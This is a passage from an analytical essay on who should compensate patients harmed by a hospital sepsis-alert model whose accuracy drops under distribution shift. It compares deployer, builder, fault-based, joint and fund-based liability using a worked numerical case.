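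In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026), writing from a teaching hospital in Ghana, attempts to divide responsibility more fully. Agyei uses the Epic Sepsis Model as one of four cases of an "accountability vacuum", in which nobody clearly holds or carries out duties such as validation, monitoring and correction. Agyei proposes assigning these duties at each stage of a system's life, with a procedure for investigating incidents and a way for patients to get redress.

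This proposal fits the economics best of the five because each firm pays when it neglects a precaution it could have taken. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* makes a matching argument about fairness, that a single responsible party ends up liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

This proposal is hard to apply because someone has to establish, mostly from the firms' own records, what each firm knew, which of them could have acted, and which failure caused the injury. A firm can also reduce what it "could have known" by not looking. A builder that never runs a subgroup study can truthfully say it did not know the alert was weak on the wards. The rule therefore has to cover what a careful firm would have found out, which brings back the argument about how much testing is reasonable.

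### Both answer to the patient and settle between themselves

Another approach separates the patient's claim from the dispute between the firms. In 2014 the law professor David Vladeck proposed treating the companies behind a driverless car as a "common enterprise" and holding them liable together. A person injured in a crash could hardly work out whether the carmaker or one of its software suppliers had caused it. A 2022 article in the *American Journal of Law and Medicine* proposed common enterprise liability for clinical AI.

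For an alert that a hospital buys, the proposal would first let a patient collect full compensation from either the builder or the hospital. The patient would have to show that the alert, as the builder made it and the hospital ran it, caused an injury, but would not need to know what distribution shift is. Whichever firm paid could then demand a contribution from the other. The two firms, which hold the records, would argue over their shares at their own expense after the patient had been paid.

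The proposal favors patients but can burden whichever firm is easier to sue. A hospital is local and usually insured, while the builder may be a start-up in another state with little money. The hospital could have to pay for harm from a faulty update that it had no way to detect, and recover nothing from the builder. Many American states have restricted joint liability for this reason.

It also leaves the question of incentives to the second step, which needs a rule for dividing the cost. If the firms split everything equally to save on legal fees, the hospital in the table stops testing. If they divide the cost by fault, they need all the evidence that the previous proposal needs, though the patient no longer has to wait for that evidence. If the contract decides, the firm with more bargaining power can push most of the cost onto the other before anyone is hurt.

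### Paying from an insurance pool or a fund

The remaining proposal is for a pool or fund, rather than either firm, to compensate patients. In an insurance pool, builders and hospitals pay premiums and the pool covers claims. A no-fault fund pays injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. New Zealand covers injuries from medical treatment in general. In the *Milbank Quarterly* in 2021, Maliha, Gerke and colleagues discussed a similar compensation system as one option for medical AI. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a fund.

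A fund can pay quickly and, unlike a fault-based rule, can pay when no one did anything wrong. But flat contributions would remove nearly every reason to take care. If the 100 hospitals share the cost of injuries equally and one skips its $50,000 test, expected harm at that hospital rises from $40,000 to $120,000 a year. The extra $80,000 adds $800 to each hospital's contribution, so the hospital that skipped the test is $49,200 better off.

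Insurers normally charge careless customers more, but past claims are a poor guide here, since even an alert badly affected by distribution shift may produce one successful claim in several years. An insurer could instead give a discount to hospitals that run the silent test and to builders that publish results by subgroup. It might then become the body that enforces testing, and it would see results from many sites, which neither firm does alone. Insurers would first have to learn to judge the tests, and they have little experience with this.

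A no-fault fund also has to decide which injuries count. The vaccine programme can presume a cause from a table of injuries and time limits, but nothing similar exists for missed alerts. At its promised sensitivity of 60%, the invented hospital's alert misses 144 sepsis cases a year, and at 45% it misses 198. If the fund paid every injured patient among them, it would mostly be insuring against sepsis. Paying only for misses due to shift would require identifying them one by one, which would remove much of the saving in legal costs.

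### The five proposals applied to one missed case

We can now test all five proposals on the running example. The alert catches 45% of the hospital's sepsis cases instead of the 60% that the builder published. The builder knew, but did not publish, that the alert caught 70% of cases present on arrival and 40% of those that began in hospital. Suppose also that the hospital changed a laboratory code without checking the interface, and that this lowered the rate in the second group from 40% to 32.5%. A patient develops sepsis on a ward, no alert fires, treatment comes late, and the injury is valued at $2 million.

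Dividing the $2 million in the same proportions as the 15 points would make the builder's share depend on a choice of arithmetic. If the builder answers for the patient mix that it failed to disclose, it would owe $1.33 million or $1.67 million, depending on which change the investigator makes first.

Such a division would also be wrong about the patient's loss. The mix of patients lowers the hospital's average but does not make the alert worse for any individual patient. A patient whose sepsis began on a ward had a 60% chance of being missed at the builder's test sites and has a 67.5% chance here. If the alert still misses everyone it would have missed before, the chance that a missed ward patient was missed because of the decline is 7.5/67.5, or about 11%. The earlier figure of 27% was based on treating the whole fall as a loss of accuracy, but in this version of the case part of the fall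 comes from the mix of patients.

If the firms stored the inputs, they can correct the laboratory code and run the patient's record through the alert again. If the alert now fires, the hospital's coding change caused the miss. If it does not, the patient was one of the many ward cases that the alert misses everywhere. The complaint is then that the hospital was not told the 40% figure, which might have led it to keep up its nurses' routine sepsis checks on the wards.

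| Proposal | Who pays the patient | Who had a financial reason to test | If the builder is insolvent | If nobody could have foreseen the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer answers | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital still pays | The hospital pays |
| The builder answers | The builder | The builder, which cannot see the hospital's codes | The patient gets little | The builder pays |
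| Each answers for what it could know and control | The firm whose failure caused the miss | Both | The patient loses the builder's share | Probably nobody pays |
| Both answer jointly | Either firm | Both, if they later divide the cost by fault | The hospital pays everything | Both pay |
| A pool or fund pays | The pool or fund | Neither, if contributions are flat | The pool or fund still pays | A no-fault fund pays |

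The firm that pays for the harm may not be the one that can make the **repair**. The hospital can correct its own code, which would restore sensitivity to 40% for ward cases and 50% overall. Getting beyond 50% without many more false alarms requires a better model, which only the builder can supply. If the deployer answers for everything, it has to buy that work from a builder with no stake in the result. If the builder answers for everything, it may want to correct the code but needs the hospital's staff to do it. The third proposal assigns each repair to the firm that can make it. Joint liability gives both firms a reason to want the alert fixed, but also a reason to wait for the other to pay. A fund gives neither firm a reason to fix the alert unless it makes prompt repair a condition of cover.

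Testing would have taken little effort from either firm in this case. The builder already had the two figures and only needed to publish them, and the hospital could have run its test in an afternoon. A rule that always holds the same firm responsible would have prompted only one of these steps. If the builder had published the figures, the hospital would have known how many ward cases to expect the alert to miss. That would change the division of responsibility under the third proposal, but not under the first two, which ignore what either firm disclosed.

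**Insolvency** can weaken a firm's reason to prevent accidents as well as leave patients unpaid. A builder with $300,000 in assets can lose only $300,000, so it has little reason to guard against a $2 million claim. Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. If both firms are jointly liable and the builder pays its $300,000, the hospital that deployed the model owes the other $1.7 million. The AMA demands that AI companies carry insurance, which would protect the patient under every proposal that has the builder pay the patient. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation from an insurance programme for nurses, advises buyers to bargain for adequate developer insurance, but small hospitals are the least able to secure it this way. Hospitals can go bankrupt too, and if only the deployer is liable, the patient cannot recover the money from a solvent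 builder.

The proposals differ most over **unforeseeable shifts**. Suppose a new virus had caused the miss in the first week of an outbreak, before either firm could have known. The third proposal would then hold nobody responsible. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that legal responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on what its user could foresee and what precautions were taken. The AMA's policy would protect the physician as well, so the patient would bear the whole $2 million loss. Strict liability for either firm would avoid this, but it could not make that firm more careful about something it had no way to expect. The objection that a no-fault fund weakens the reason to take care is weakest here, because no amount of care would have helped. It becomes stronger as the outbreak continues, because a hospital that watches its alerts should notice the change after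 a few weeks.
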